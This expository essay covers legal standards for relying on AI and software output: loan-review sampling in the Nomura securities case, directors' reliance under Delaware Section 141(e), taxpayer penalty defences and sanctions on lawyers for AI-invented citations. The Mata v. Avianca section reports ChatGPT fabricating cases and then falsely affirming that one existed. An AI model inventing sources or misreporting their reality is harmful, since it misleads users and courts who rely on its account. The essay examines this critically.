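In a separate review, outside firms graded loans on whether their files complied with the law and with the lender's own guidelines, which set limits on matters such as a borrower's debts. The guidelines mattered because the offering documents described the loans to investors as generally meeting them. The firms checked every loan in most of the smaller pools that Nomura bought, but only a sample of between 20% and 50% of the loans in each of 30 large pools. Those large pools supplied 82% of the loans in the securities.

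The samples were large but not random. LEVELS, a program made by the rating agency Standard & Poor's, chose about 90% of each one by picking the loans that looked riskiest on the tape. Nomura's staff picked the rest by hand. Targeting risky loans is a sensible way to find bad ones, but LEVELS relied only on the lenders' figures. If a lender had overstated a borrower's income, the loan would look safer and the program would be less likely to select it. Kohout complained about the method at the time. At RBS, which also targeted borrowers with low credit scores, an employee pointed out that not all the fraud the bank found was in those loans.

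The method also gave Nomura no reliable information about the loans it had not checked. As Cote explained, someone who has examined the 100 riskiest loans in a pool does not know whether the next 100 are nearly as bad.

The lease team would make the same mistake if it read only the 500 entries where the AI system reported the least confidence. If the system misread an unusual rent clause but reported high confidence, nobody would check that entry. The corrections would improve the table, but the team still would not know the error rate. It would do better to read some leases chosen at random, to estimate the error rate, and others chosen because they look suspicious.

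The courts did not require random samples. Cote left open whether the law ever does, and accepted that a reasonable review need not cover every file. In 2011 the SEC told issuers of such securities that they could review a representative sample, provided they looked further if the results warranted it. The SEC did not ban targeted samples, but the Second Circuit treated Nomura's use of them as part of a course of unreasonable conduct.

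### Loans regrouped after the check

Nomura sampled the pools it was buying from lenders. Weeks or months later, its traders assembled securities from loans in those pools, including loans nobody had checked. They chose the loans by credit score, region and other features they thought buyers wanted, and one security drew on 71 pools. Cote considered this the most fundamental fault. Even a good sample of the original pools would not have been representative of the new groups, because the traders might have concentrated the defective loans in a few of them.

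This is easy to do by accident with a table made by AI. Suppose a team carefully checks a random sample and finds that 2% of the 10,000 lease entries, or 200, are wrong, and that most of these overstate the rent. The landlord then backs the bonds with only the 2,000 leases that have the highest rents in the table. Overstated rents are more likely than correct ones to make the list. If 120 of the 200 wrong entries do, the error rate in the offering is 6%, three times what the team measured, even though nobody has altered an entry. A new version of the AI system or a batch of leases in an unfamiliar format could also make an old sample misleading. Drawing the sample from the final set, after the last change, avoids these problems. Nomura could have done this, since it received all the files after buying the loans, but there was no evidence that it opened any it had not already reviewed.

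Nomura's findings also did not reach the investors. The offering documents took their figures from a database of the lenders' original data, and Cote found that staff never entered their review results in it. The documents therefore gave loan-to-value ratios for the 162 loans based on appraisals that the brokers' opinions had contradicted. The accounting firm Deloitte recalculated figures for the documents but did not audit whether the underlying data were true. A lease team would repeat both errors if it kept its corrections in a separate spreadsheet, printed the system's original table, and then had someone confirm only that the columns added up.

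### High rejection rates and no larger samples

Nomura rejected 15.2% of the loans it sampled from the pools behind the securities. An internal email from Neil Spagna, Kohout's successor, had described a rejection rate of 7% to 8% as typical for most subprime deals and 12% as much higher than usual. In one pool, Nomura sampled 30% of the loans, rejected nearly two-thirds of that sample, and bought the remaining 70% of the pool untested. Nomura blamed an unusual problem with the paperwork, but Cote replied that this did not explain why it had bought the untested loans.

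Nomura did not enlarge any of its 30 samples. For half of the pools, it had agreed with the lender beforehand to limit how many loans it would check. Spagna asked for more checks on one of these pools, where the limit was 25%, but there is no evidence that they took place. Loans from that pool made up nearly half of the loan group backing one of the securities.

Nomura's best argument was that it had checked nearly 40% of the loans and removed most of the bad ones it found, but removing them did nothing about bad loans outside the sample. At trial, its lawyer complained of an "impossible" double bind, since the FHFA criticised Nomura both for rejecting loans and for letting them through. Cote disagreed, because a bank whose review turns up a disturbing number of bad loans can remove them, check more of the others, decline the pool or describe the loans accurately.

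Nomura produced a calculation for the litigation that assumed the unchecked loans were defective at the same rate as the checked loans from the same pools. By that estimate, about 1,698 of the 9,628 unchecked loans were defective. Cote added 418 loans that Nomura had kept despite a final failing grade and the 162 with failed valuations. The total was 2,278 loans, or one in seven, on assumptions that favoured Nomura.

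Suppose the lease team reads 500 leases at random, finds 75 wrong entries and corrects them. At the same rate, about 1,425 of the other 9,500 entries are still wrong, even though the reviewers may feel that the check has worked. The true figure is probably nearer 1,800, because the team's check finds only 80% of errors.

Many loans also passed because Nomura or RBS overruled the reviewer. In 2006 and early 2007 Nomura accepted 58% of the loans that Clayton, one of its outside reviewers, had failed. RBS overruled 30 of Clayton's 33 failing grades for one sample in little more than an hour. An override can be legitimate, since lenders' guidelines allowed exceptions for borrowers with other strengths, such as a large deposit. But RBS had no records from the time to show what strengths it had found in the 30 loans. It would be similarly hard to defend a reviewer who dismissed dozens of an AI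 system's warnings within minutes and recorded no reasons.

Nomura commissioned one audit of its loan reviews. In August 2006 an outside auditor re-examined 109 loans that had passed and concluded that seven should have failed and another 29 lacked documents needed to judge them. The audit was valuable because it tested the detection rate, the share of bad loans that the review could find. Nomura changed nothing in response, and the sales of four of the seven securities in the case closed after it received the results.

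### Incomplete files

RBS asked for the files of 250 loans behind one security and received 102. Nomura said it had no scanned images of the others. RBS reviewed what it had and did not ask for the paper files. For another security, Brian Farrell, who led RBS's reviews, called the loans "crap" and wanted to check a quarter of them. A colleague reminded him that RBS did not own the pool. RBS eventually asked for 368 files out of 5,136, and again settled for fewer when 60 were missing.

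Cote observed that RBS did not seem to have considered whether the missing files belonged to the most troubled loans. Files often go missing for reasons connected with their contents. An AI system may skip a lease because the scan is faint or the amendments are handwritten, and is also more likely to misread such a lease. If the team samples only the leases that the system processed, the system's error rate will look too low.

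The team can calculate how much the missing leases might affect the error rate. Suppose it selects 500 leases, cannot find 60 of them, and discovers nine wrong entries among the other 440. The error rate is about 2% if the entries for the missing leases are wrong as often as the others, and nearly 14% if they are all wrong. A difference that large is a reason to look for the paper copies.

### The appeal and the defence of industry custom

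In 2017 the Second Circuit upheld a judgment requiring the defendants to pay $806 million in exchange for the securities. The FHFA had by then dropped its Section 11 claim, so the court applied Section 12 of the Securities Act, which protects a seller who did not know a statement was false and could not have found out by taking reasonable care. The SEC regards this standard as less demanding than Section 11's, but the banks still did not meet it.

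The court listed four considerations that help determine what reasonable care requires: the nature of the transaction, the defendant's role in it, the warning signs the defendant knew of and how it responded, and the practice of the industry. It thought the warning signs and the response to them were perhaps the most important. The defendant's role also mattered, because Nomura had better access to the loan files than anyone else, while an outside underwriter such as RBS is often the only party in a sale with a reason to be sceptical. RBS had relied entirely on Nomura's reviews for two of the securities. For one of them, it saw little more than a one-page summary, which carried a warning that it was incomplete and might be inaccurate.

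The banks' main argument on appeal was that they had followed industry practice. Other firms also used LEVELS, hired outside reviewers and checked loans only once, before buying them. Freddie Mac, one of the eventual buyers, had inspected Nomura's methods and rated them satisfactory.

The court replied that the banks were picking out the practices that matched the custom, without showing that their conduct as a whole did. More importantly, an industry's custom is persuasive but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care. The court relied on *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision in which Judge Learned Hand held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm. The tugs missed the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Most owners did not supply radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that "courts must in the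 end say what is required". By the same reasoning, a lease team could be careless for ignoring cheap comparison software, even if most other teams ignored it too.

The Second Circuit added that custom carries less weight when a few firms control the practice and no court has examined it before. It saw mortgage securities before the financial crisis as a textbook case of firms competing to set the lowest possible standards for themselves. Customs for checking AI output are similarly new and mostly untested in court. A firm that skips checks because its competitors skip them is unlikely to get much protection from that, although the court also cited a warning that courts do not lightly presume a whole industry negligent.

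### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Nomura and RBS had commercial reasons not to check the loans too closely. Nomura was competing to buy loans and wanted to please the lenders, and in mid-2006 it told Clayton to relax its reviews to approve more loans. RBS checked loans less strictly when it was only underwriting than when it was buying them for itself. A lease team that trusts an AI system too much may have no such motive, and a judge might find its mistakes easier to excuse, but good faith would not be enough because the legal test is objective. People also often use AI to save money, and that motive can discourage checking much as the wish to please lenders did.

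Cote found the reviews of guidelines and legal compliance so poor that she saw no need to consider Nomura's valuation reviews separately. She criticised the valuation programme after the trial, but by then the banks had lost the defence of reasonable care. The Second Circuit upheld her decision without reviewing her ruling on loan-to-value ratios. The outcome therefore did not depend on whether the valuation software was accurate, and the case does not establish whether a bank may release a loan because a program gave it a score of zero, or how accurate the program would have to be.

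The errors also had a different origin. The lenders supplied doubtful figures, and the software failed to catch them. In the lease example, the documents may be sound and the AI system may introduce the errors. This makes checking easier in one respect, because the lease shows what the entry should have been, whereas comparing a loan file with the tape won't reveal a false income that appears in both.

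The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Second Circuit Affirms $800 Million Judgment Under Securities Act* (2017), thought that much of the decision might be peculiar to mortgage securities and the financial crisis, and expected later rulings to narrow it. The Second Circuit itself stressed that the banks had been wrong about facts they could have checked, not about a forecast. By the time they sold the securities, each loan either met the guidelines or did not. Rents and termination dates in existing leases are facts of the same kind. But if the team asked an AI system which tenants would default, there would be no file to check the answer against.

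## When company directors and taxpayers may rely on experts or software

Nomura had the loan files and staff who could judge them, but a company director may be unable to value a business, and a taxpayer may be unable to interpret the tax code. US law often protects both when they follow competent advice that turns out to be wrong. Taxpayers have asked courts to extend this protection to advice from software, and the courts' decisions are the closest precedent for reliance on AI.

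### Directors and Section 141(e)

About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts a company's business under the direction of its board. But most directors work part-time, and H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* (2023), part of an open legal textbook, explains that they can't be expected to verify every detail others give them.

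Section 141(e) therefore makes directors "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on:

- the company's records
- information, opinions, reports or statements from its officers, employees or board committees
- the same from any other person, if the director reasonably believes that the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company selected the person with reasonable care

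Directors have other protections. Shareholders who sue over a careless decision generally have to show gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary lapse. Most large companies' charters also rule out damages from directors for carelessness altogether.

Section 141(e) does not change directors' duties under federal securities law. If the landlord in the lease example is a Delaware company, its directors can rely on an officer's report when they decide to sell bonds. But once they sign the registration statement, they have to investigate everything in it outside the expertised portions.

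### How directors lose the protection

The Delaware Supreme Court explained in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000) how shareholders can defeat this defence. Disney's president, Michael Ovitz, had left after about 14 months with severance that the shareholders valued at about $140 million. The board had relied on a pay consultant, Graef Crystal, who later regretted not making a spreadsheet of what Ovitz would receive if dismissed. The court held that the directors could still rely on Crystal, because the shareholders had not alleged specific facts that would remove the protection. It let the shareholders file a new complaint, and the directors eventually won at trial.

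The court gave six examples of facts that would be enough. To see how they might apply to AI, suppose the landlord's board pays $300 million for another 1,000 leased shops because an AI system has read the leases and forecast the rent. The forecast proves far too high, and shareholders sue. This example assumes for now that Section 141(e) can cover software.

Directors lose this protection if they did not rely on the expert. Shareholders could show this if the board agreed to the purchase before anyone ran the analysis, or if no director opened the results. The system's logs would make this easier to prove than if a consultant had given the advice orally.

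It also fails if the directors relied in bad faith, for example because they knew that the system had overestimated the rent on the company's last three purchases. AI makes it easier for a director who wants the deal to rerun the analysis with slightly different instructions until the purchase looks profitable, then show the board only the last version. Rerunning a model takes almost no time or money, whereas shopping around for a friendly consultant takes time and leaves witnesses. Uebler argues in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* that the section should protect even directors with a personal interest in a transaction if they reasonably relied on an expert in good faith. That is harder to accept when the expert is an AI system that the interested director can rerun until its output supports the deal.

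Directors must also have reasonably believed that the subject was within the expert's competence. A system that extracts rents accurately may be poor at predicting which tenants will leave. If the board had seen good results from a test of rent extraction on similar leases, it could reasonably believe the extracted rents, but the test would not support the predictions about tenants.

Directors can lose the defence if they were responsible for a careless choice of expert. Their position would be weak if they had told staff to use whatever chatbot was cheapest, and much stronger if they had asked which system the staff used and how it had performed. A company that hires a consultant knows who will do the work, but one that licenses an AI system may find that the vendor has since replaced the model the company tested.

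Even if the expert never raised an issue, directors lose their protection if the issue was material, the information was reasonably available, and the issue was so obvious that failing to consider it was grossly negligent. Suppose the forecast assumes that the five largest tenants will renew, though all their leases expire next year. A director who has never read a lease could catch this omission by asking when the largest leases end. The standard is lenient, however, because Crystal's failure to add up the severance was not enough to defeat the Disney board's defence.

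No advice protects a decision that amounts to fraud or waste. *AI In The C-Suite* (Mojica, 2026) quotes the court's definition of waste as an exchange so one-sided that no business person of sound judgment could think the company had received adequate value. If the 1,000 shops brought in only $1 million a year and had no prospect of earning more, paying $300 million for them might be waste, even if an expert or an AI system recommended it.

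Shareholders have to allege these facts in detail before they have access to most of the company's documents. A board that checked nothing may therefore win because shareholders cannot show that it failed to check. This makes a Delaware ruling in a board's favour only weak evidence that its checking was adequate. Under Section 11, the same lack of evidence would count against the directors.

### Whether Section 141(e) covers AI

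The textual objection to relying on an AI system is that the section requires an outside expert to be a "person", and an AI system is not an officer, employee or committee either. Mojica notes that every case under the section so far has involved information produced by humans. California's equivalent raises the same problem because it applies only to statements from specified people, according to JD Supra.

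The Delaware statute also covers reliance on the company's records, and it doesn't require that a person made them. Accounting software already produces many of these records, and directors rely on them every day, so a board could argue that an AI-made lease table in the company's files is no different. This argument is plausible when the system only records a lease's terms. It is much weaker for a forecast, because otherwise a company could protect reliance on any AI opinion by saving it in its files. McLean rejected a similar argument about the lawyers' drafting in BarChris.

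A vendor could also be the expert, since Delaware law counts companies as persons. This works if the vendor studies the leases and delivers a report. A vendor that only licenses the software gives the board no opinion about the 1,000 shops.

The safest reading of section 141(e) is that directors rely on the officers who present the AI system's output, since the section lists officers and does not prevent them from using software. Mojica asks whether directors are protected when they rely on experts who rely on AI. On this reading they can be, but the board needs some reason to think the officer has validated the tool. An officer who forwards a forecast from an untested system is like the appraiser who signs a valuation based on the lease table without opening a lease.

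The law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that reliance under Section 141(e) must be "systematic and informed". Directors don't have to understand how a model works internally, but they should make sure someone validates it, reviews it periodically and reports serious problems to them.

Matera mainly discusses directors' duty to oversee the company, which they breach only through bad faith, such as consciously ignoring red flags. If an AI system does the monitoring, its failures may keep red flags from appearing. Matera therefore recommends watching for signs that the system is failing, such as a fall in the number of alerts or a regulator's inquiry about something the system never reported.

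Mojica imagines a system that catches only 40% of potential illegal kickbacks (payments for referring business). The board might still escape liability because it had a monitoring system. This gives directors an incentive not to measure the system's detection rate, because they cannot consciously ignore a low rate they don't know about. Mojica wants Delaware to write new rules for AI. Matera thinks the existing standard is adequate, and that AI changes only how directors prove their good faith. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) reported in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk as of May 2026, so neither view had been tested there.

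Mojica does not specify what the new rules should contain. Lawmakers could extend the protection to AI output if the company had tested the system on the same task and a named officer had approved the result. They could also tighten the law by requiring boards that use AI for monitoring to find out how much it misses, which would remove the incentive not to measure this.

### Taxpayers who rely on an adviser

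Americans who underpay their taxes owe the shortfall with interest, and may owe a penalty, commonly 20% of the shortfall. They can avoid the penalty by showing that they had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, but they still have to pay the tax. Leniency therefore does less financial harm here than in securities law, where excusing an underwriter can leave investors with a loss.

Taxpayers often argue that they followed professional advice. In *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court required them to prove three things:

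1. The adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify the reliance.
2. The taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information.
3. The taxpayer actually relied in good faith on the adviser's judgment.

The taxpayers in that case, doctors and their companies, lost. They had deducted payments into supposed employee benefit plans that largely bought life insurance for the doctors, and they had relied on people who sold insurance. A software company's claim that its product can handle any tax question has a similar weakness, because the company profits if customers believe it.

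Relying on a genuine specialist can protect taxpayers from penalties. Federal Tax Procedure (2026), a blog for tax lawyers, describes a recent case in which the George family avoided some penalties because they had relied on alliantgroup, a major adviser on the research tax credit.

The Supreme Court limited this defence in *United States v. Boyle* (1985). Robert Boyle, the executor of his mother's estate, left the tax return to a lawyer, whose office filed it three months late. The court upheld the penalty because anyone can find out a deadline and make sure the return is filed on time. It accepted that a taxpayer can rely on a lawyer's advice about whether tax is due, because most people cannot judge such advice, and having to get a second opinion would defeat the purpose of hiring an expert.

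Under Boyle, the duty to check depends partly on what the person could have checked without expertise. McLean similarly excused Grant from auditing BarChris but not from looking at its contracts.

By this reasoning, a court might excuse a taxpayer who followed an AI system's wrong answer about a foreign trust, but not one who believed an AI agent's false report that it had filed a return. A couple lost a similar case, *Spottiswood v. United States* (2018), after they thought they had filed their return through the tax program TurboTax and did not notice that the IRS had rejected it electronically.

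### Tax software in court

In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), a taxpayer blamed tax software for errors in his returns. The Tax Court replied that such software "is only as good as the information one inputs into it", and found no evidence that the errors came from anything but his own negligence. Later courts have often repeated this sentence. It is a good answer when the user entered a wrong figure, but it does not address software that produces a wrong result from correct information.

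The taxpayer won in *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011). He had bought an upgraded version of his usual software for an unfamiliar form, which reported a share of another entity's income. He made a data entry mistake that left some interest off the return. The court treated this as an isolated slip by someone who had made a real effort to get the return right.

Olsen offers AI users limited support because the software had not given the taxpayer bad advice, and because the decision was a summary opinion, which other courts are not bound to follow. It is still useful because the court considered how carefully he had used the software and did not assume he was careless just because his return was wrong.

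Dealers Auto Auction, a car auction house in Phoenix, had to file a form each time a customer paid more than $10,000 in cash. According to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest LLC v. Commissioner*, the company failed to file forms in 2014, faced $21,200 in proposed penalties, and bought a program called AuctionMaster to help. In 2016 the program produced 116 forms. The IRS found that another 266 were required and proposed $118,140 in penalties.

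The IRS argued that the company could not delegate its duty to file, citing Boyle. The Tax Court disagreed in 2025 because the company complained that the program had failed to tell it that forms were due, and Boyle does not rule out an excuse for someone wrongly advised about whether they had to file. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) adds that the court rejected the IRS's "blanket assertion" that a software malfunction can never be reasonable cause. A malfunction could count as an event beyond the company's control if the company had used the program correctly.

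The company lost anyway, because it could not prove that the program had malfunctioned. It had no evidence about how staff had installed the program, what training they had, or whether they had entered the payments accurately. The manual described printing forms on request and did not mention filing them automatically. The company had also failed to act on a red flag. It had needed at least 212 forms in 2014, but the program produced only 116 two years later, and nobody had explained the drop of almost half.

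The program had produced only 116 of the 382 forms required. A careful review of those 116 would not have revealed the shortfall, since every one of them could have been perfect. Only a comparison with an outside figure, such as the number of large cash payments in the bank records, would have revealed it. A lease team could similarly compare the number of termination rights in its table with the number the landlord reported last year.

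The case closest to a chatbot user's situation is *Huang v. United States of America* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Jiaxing Huang's parents, who lived abroad, gave her money in 2015 and 2016 to help her move to the United States and buy a house. TurboTax told users who had received a gift that "you don't report anything". This is generally right for gifts from Americans, since the giver does any reporting, but recipients of large gifts from abroad must file a special form. Huang learned of the rule in April 2018 and promptly filed the forms. The IRS imposed penalties of about $91,000, which it eventually reduced to $36,495.50.

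Huang, representing herself, sued for a refund. She argued that TurboTax was the kind of competent professional that the Neonatology test requires. The IRS replied that she had not consulted a professional and had not alleged that she entered complete and accurate information about the gifts. The judge refused to dismiss her claim, citing the program's explicit statement, her inexperience, the obscurity of the rule and her quick correction. The judge also noted that the IRS cancels more than two-thirds of these penalties.

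This was only a first step, because at that stage a judge must accept the claimant's version of the facts. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS's Penalty Policy for Foreign Gifts Discourages Compliance* concluded that it was still undecided whether information from TurboTax can count as advice. There appears to be no later published ruling on the outcome of Huang's claim.

A similar case, *Zhang v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026), is under way in the same court. Jinming Zhang filed her 2017 return with TurboTax and did not report $287,108 in wedding gifts from her family in China. The IRS conceded that her claim of reasonable cause should go forward, so the court has not yet had to decide whether she could rely on the program. Her position may be harder than Huang's because tax regulations take account of a taxpayer's education and experience, and Zhang has studied for a master's degree in accounting and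 worked as an auditor.

### Chatbots and accountants who use AI

No court appears to have ruled on whether a taxpayer can avoid a penalty by relying on a chatbot. Wood (2026) reports in *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause—Not For AI Tax Research* that the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS that helps taxpayers, considers such reliance unlikely to be reasonable unless a tax professional has vetted the advice. This view does not bind the courts, but it suggests how the IRS may treat a taxpayer before a case reaches court.

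A chatbot user would struggle to meet *Neonatology*'s requirement of a competent professional. In *Dasent v. Commissioner* (2018), the Tax Court held that tax software is not professional advice. The user would have a better chance under the broader approach in *Huang*, where the program's statement was only one of several facts in the taxpayer's favour. Another Tax Court decision, *Morales v. Commissioner* (2012), suggests that relying on software might be reasonable if there is evidence of an error in its programming or instructions.

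That evidence is easier to get from TurboTax than from a chatbot. Huang could produce a screenshot of a fixed statement that other users also saw. A chatbot's answer depends on how the user phrases the question, and the same question may get a different answer the next day. A taxpayer who wants to rely on a chatbot's answer should at least keep the full conversation and note which version of the chatbot they used.

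The IRS also runs its own chatbots. Cohn (2026), in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*, reports that their incorrect answers could lead people to file incorrect returns. It seems unfair to penalise a taxpayer for believing the tax authority's own software. US law requires the IRS to cancel penalties caused by its mistaken written advice if the taxpayer asked a specific question in writing and gave accurate information. But the statute refers to advice from an "officer or employee", which raises much the same textual problem as "person" in Section 141(e).

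Gray Reed asks whether taxpayers are still protected if they rely on an accountant who uses AI. They probably should be, as long as they have no reason to think the accountant is passing on unchecked answers, because they have hired a competent professional and cannot supervise the work. If the accountant mentions that the answer came straight from a chatbot, the taxpayer can no longer claim to be relying on the accountant's judgment.

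The accountant has less protection. In Bloomberg Government's *Don't Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (2026), the tax practitioner Pramod Kumar Siva applies Boyle to tax advisers. He reasons that checking that a cited case exists is a clerical task, so leaving it to AI is a failure of ordinary care. The Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* describes Clinco, a 2026 Tax Court case, as a warning about invented citations.

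Treasury rules let tax practitioners rely on other people's work in some circumstances. Siva wants the Treasury to declare that this defence does not cover generative AI, which would make practitioners strictly liable for submitting legal authorities invented by AI. The rule would add little work for careful practitioners, because looking up a case quickly shows whether it exists. Strict liability would be much harder to justify for a practitioner who uses AI to classify 10,000 expenses, since even a diligent check would miss some errors.

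### Which conditions an AI system can meet

The rules for directors and taxpayers both depend on whether the adviser or tool was competent in the matter, was carefully selected, and received full and accurate information, and whether the person actually relied on it in good faith and there was no obvious error. Reliance on an AI system can meet most of these conditions in substance, even where the law requires a person or a professional.

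Courts usually infer a human adviser's competence from qualifications and experience. AI systems have no licence, but users can test them far more thoroughly than clients test an accountant. If a system reads 300 randomly chosen leases whose terms are already known and makes no mistakes, its error rate on leases of that kind is probably below 1%. The test has to use the same version and the same task as the actual work. A high bar exam score or a vendor's overall accuracy figure would be weak evidence that the system can find termination rights in old leases.

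The user is responsible for selecting carefully, so this requirement is no harder to meet with an AI system than with a human expert. A company can record which systems it compared, the test results, who made the choice and when the vendor last changed the model. An individual taxpayer can't do all this, but for someone with a simple return, it may be enough to choose an established tax program over a general chatbot. Advertising is poor evidence in either case. AuctionMaster's promotional material claimed IRS approval, and its buyer still lost.

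If an AI system keeps a log, it is easy to prove what a user told it, but the user may not know which facts matter. An accountant who hears about a large gift from a client's parents would probably ask where they live. It seems unfair to blame a user for leaving this out if the program's questions didn't cover it, but a user who skips a question about it has not given the program the necessary information. In Huang's case, a complete record of the program's questions and her answers could settle much of the dispute.

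Logs can also show that the user actually relied on the output, if they include every attempt. Someone who saved only the answer they liked would have trouble proving good faith. The standard notice that AI can make mistakes probably does not defeat good faith by itself, because it appears with right and wrong answers alike. But the notice does make it harder to argue that the vendor was offering expert advice.

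Whether an error is obvious depends on its size and on who is looking. Wood gives the example of a taxpayer who copies a figure from a payer's incorrect form. If the taxpayer earned $300,000 and the form gives $285,000, copying it may be an honest mistake. If the form gives $300, it is much harder to believe the taxpayer didn't notice. The same reasoning applies to rents in an AI-made table.

This condition limits how much the two doctrines can help professionals. The doctrines protect people who could not have judged the expert's work, but the bankers and lawyers behind the lease bonds know how to read a lease. For any single entry in the table, these professionals are closer to Boyle, who could have looked up the deadline, than to a taxpayer baffled by the rules on foreign gifts. Their best argument for relying on the AI system is that there are 10,000 leases, which concerns how much work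 checking would take rather than whether they have the expertise to do it.

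## What courts require of lawyers who use AI

The rules that excuse directors and taxpayers for relying on an expert assume they can't judge the expert's work. A lawyer who files a brief usually can, because the cases it cites are in databases any lawyer can search. Courts therefore excuse very little when a citation is false. They have decided far less about how thoroughly a lawyer must check an AI system's reasoning.

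### Reasonable inquiry under Rule 11

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to papers filed in US federal civil cases. A lawyer or self-represented party who signs or files a paper, or later argues from it, certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

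The test is objective. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (June 2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi explained that judges consider what lawyers had done by the time they signed, and that good faith alone is no defence. An argument can be wrong without breaking the rule. Under the cases Judge Castel collected in *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer breaks it by making an argument that had no chance of success or that existing decisions clearly ruled out.

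A judge cannot always punish a lawyer who broke the rule. If the opposing side asks for sanctions, the lawyer can avoid them by withdrawing or correcting the paper within 21 days. After that, the judge can punish a statement that was objectively unreasonable. If the judge raises the matter instead, federal courts in New York also require bad faith. The Mississippi court did not require it in *Withers*, where it fined two lawyers on its own initiative for carelessness alone.

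Judges themselves started the sanctions proceedings in most of the AI cases described below. Their rulings therefore focus on how honestly the lawyers behaved after someone found the error, and give less guidance than one might expect on how much checking would have been enough.

### Invented cases in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to practise in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers that Schwartz wrote. Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for such claims. When he then asked for cases to support the argument, ChatGPT made them up.

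Each lawyer skipped a check that would have taken minutes. Schwartz searched for the main case, *Varghese*, could not find it, and still cited it to the court. LoDuca read the brief for grammar and flow but opened none of the cases, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. When Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it answered that the case existed and was available on Westlaw, a legal database. This was not independent verification, because ChatGPT had invented the case.

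Even a quick reading of *Varghese* should have raised doubts. The supposed decision begins as a claim over one man's death and becomes another man's claim that an airline refused to let him board. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

Castel held that a fake opinion is not "existing law", so a lawyer cannot satisfy Rule 11 by citing one. But he punished the two lawyers because he found bad faith. Avianca's lawyers reported on 15 March 2023 that they could not find the cases. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce them, and LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Neither man admitted what had happened until 25 May, and Castel said the record would have looked quite different if they had done so in March or April. He fined them and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help with a brief.

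### More than 2,000 decisions

*AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin, 2026) is a public database of court decisions about parties who relied on content invented by AI, including *Mata*. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that the database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year. The software vendor Vaquill (2026) reported a total of 2,184 by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. Williams gives an undated figure of over 2,293.

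The database contains only errors that someone caught and a court wrote about, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. These figures therefore can't show how often AI systems invent cases or how often lawyers fail to notice. Part of the growth must come from heavier use of AI. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal complaints in which the share that a detector flagged as containing AI-written text rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026.

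### An absolute duty to check citations

The court in *Withers* quotes a 2026 ruling by the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which said that if ignorance of the risk was ever an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". One of the lawyers in *Withers* said she did not know what a hallucinated case was, but the judge did not believe her.

The Mississippi court called the duty to verify legal authorities "absolute", a word it took from an Oklahoma decision. That is consistent with Rule 11, which requires only an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances, because looking up a citation takes so little effort that it is hard to imagine when skipping it would be reasonable. McLean likewise expected the lawyer in *BarChris* to check matters that were easy to verify.

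Lawyers also cannot delegate this duty. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, Will (2026) considered a brief that a lawyer had revised with an AI tool and filed with invented quotations. The lawyer blamed an oversight during a paralegal's review. Will replied that a lawyer cannot discharge the duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". A partner can presumably still have a junior look up the citations, but the partner who signed is responsible for any false one the junior misses.

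Lawyers must check that a cited case supports their point, as well as that it exists. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduces a ruling against a lawyer named Rajan, who blamed his false citations partly on not normally practising law. The judge answered that any first-semester law student knows to make sure a cited authority supports the point. Rajan had been a lawyer for nearly 40 years and had by then paid more than $73,000 in sanctions.

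*Leiske* shows the difference between checking that a case exists and checking that it supports the claim it is cited for. The brief cited a real Delaware decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the idea that people who manage a company almost always have financial interests aligned with it. *Perconti* is about using corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea. A search for the name would have found the case but not revealed the error. After the opposing side complained, the lawyer filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions.

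Courts have rejected the argument that a fake citation is harmless if the law is as the lawyer described it. In *Withers*, the city's lead lawyer stressed that her legal propositions were correct. The court called this irrelevant and, quoting an Alabama judge, "a stroke of pure luck". The Alabama judge had reasoned that leniency for lucky lawyers would tempt those who already feel sure of the law to skip the check. In *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a New York appeals court in January 2026 likewise sanctioned a lawyer who had dismissed his fake authorities as not germane to the appeal. Section 11 of the Securities Act is similarly strict with underwriters who did not investigate.

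### Formal Opinion 512 and checks that depend on the task

Lawyers also use AI for work that has no citations to check, such as summarising contracts or planning a negotiation. The American Bar Association, the main national body for US lawyers, addressed such work in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The opinion interprets model rules of conduct that most states have adopted in some form, but it does not bind courts.

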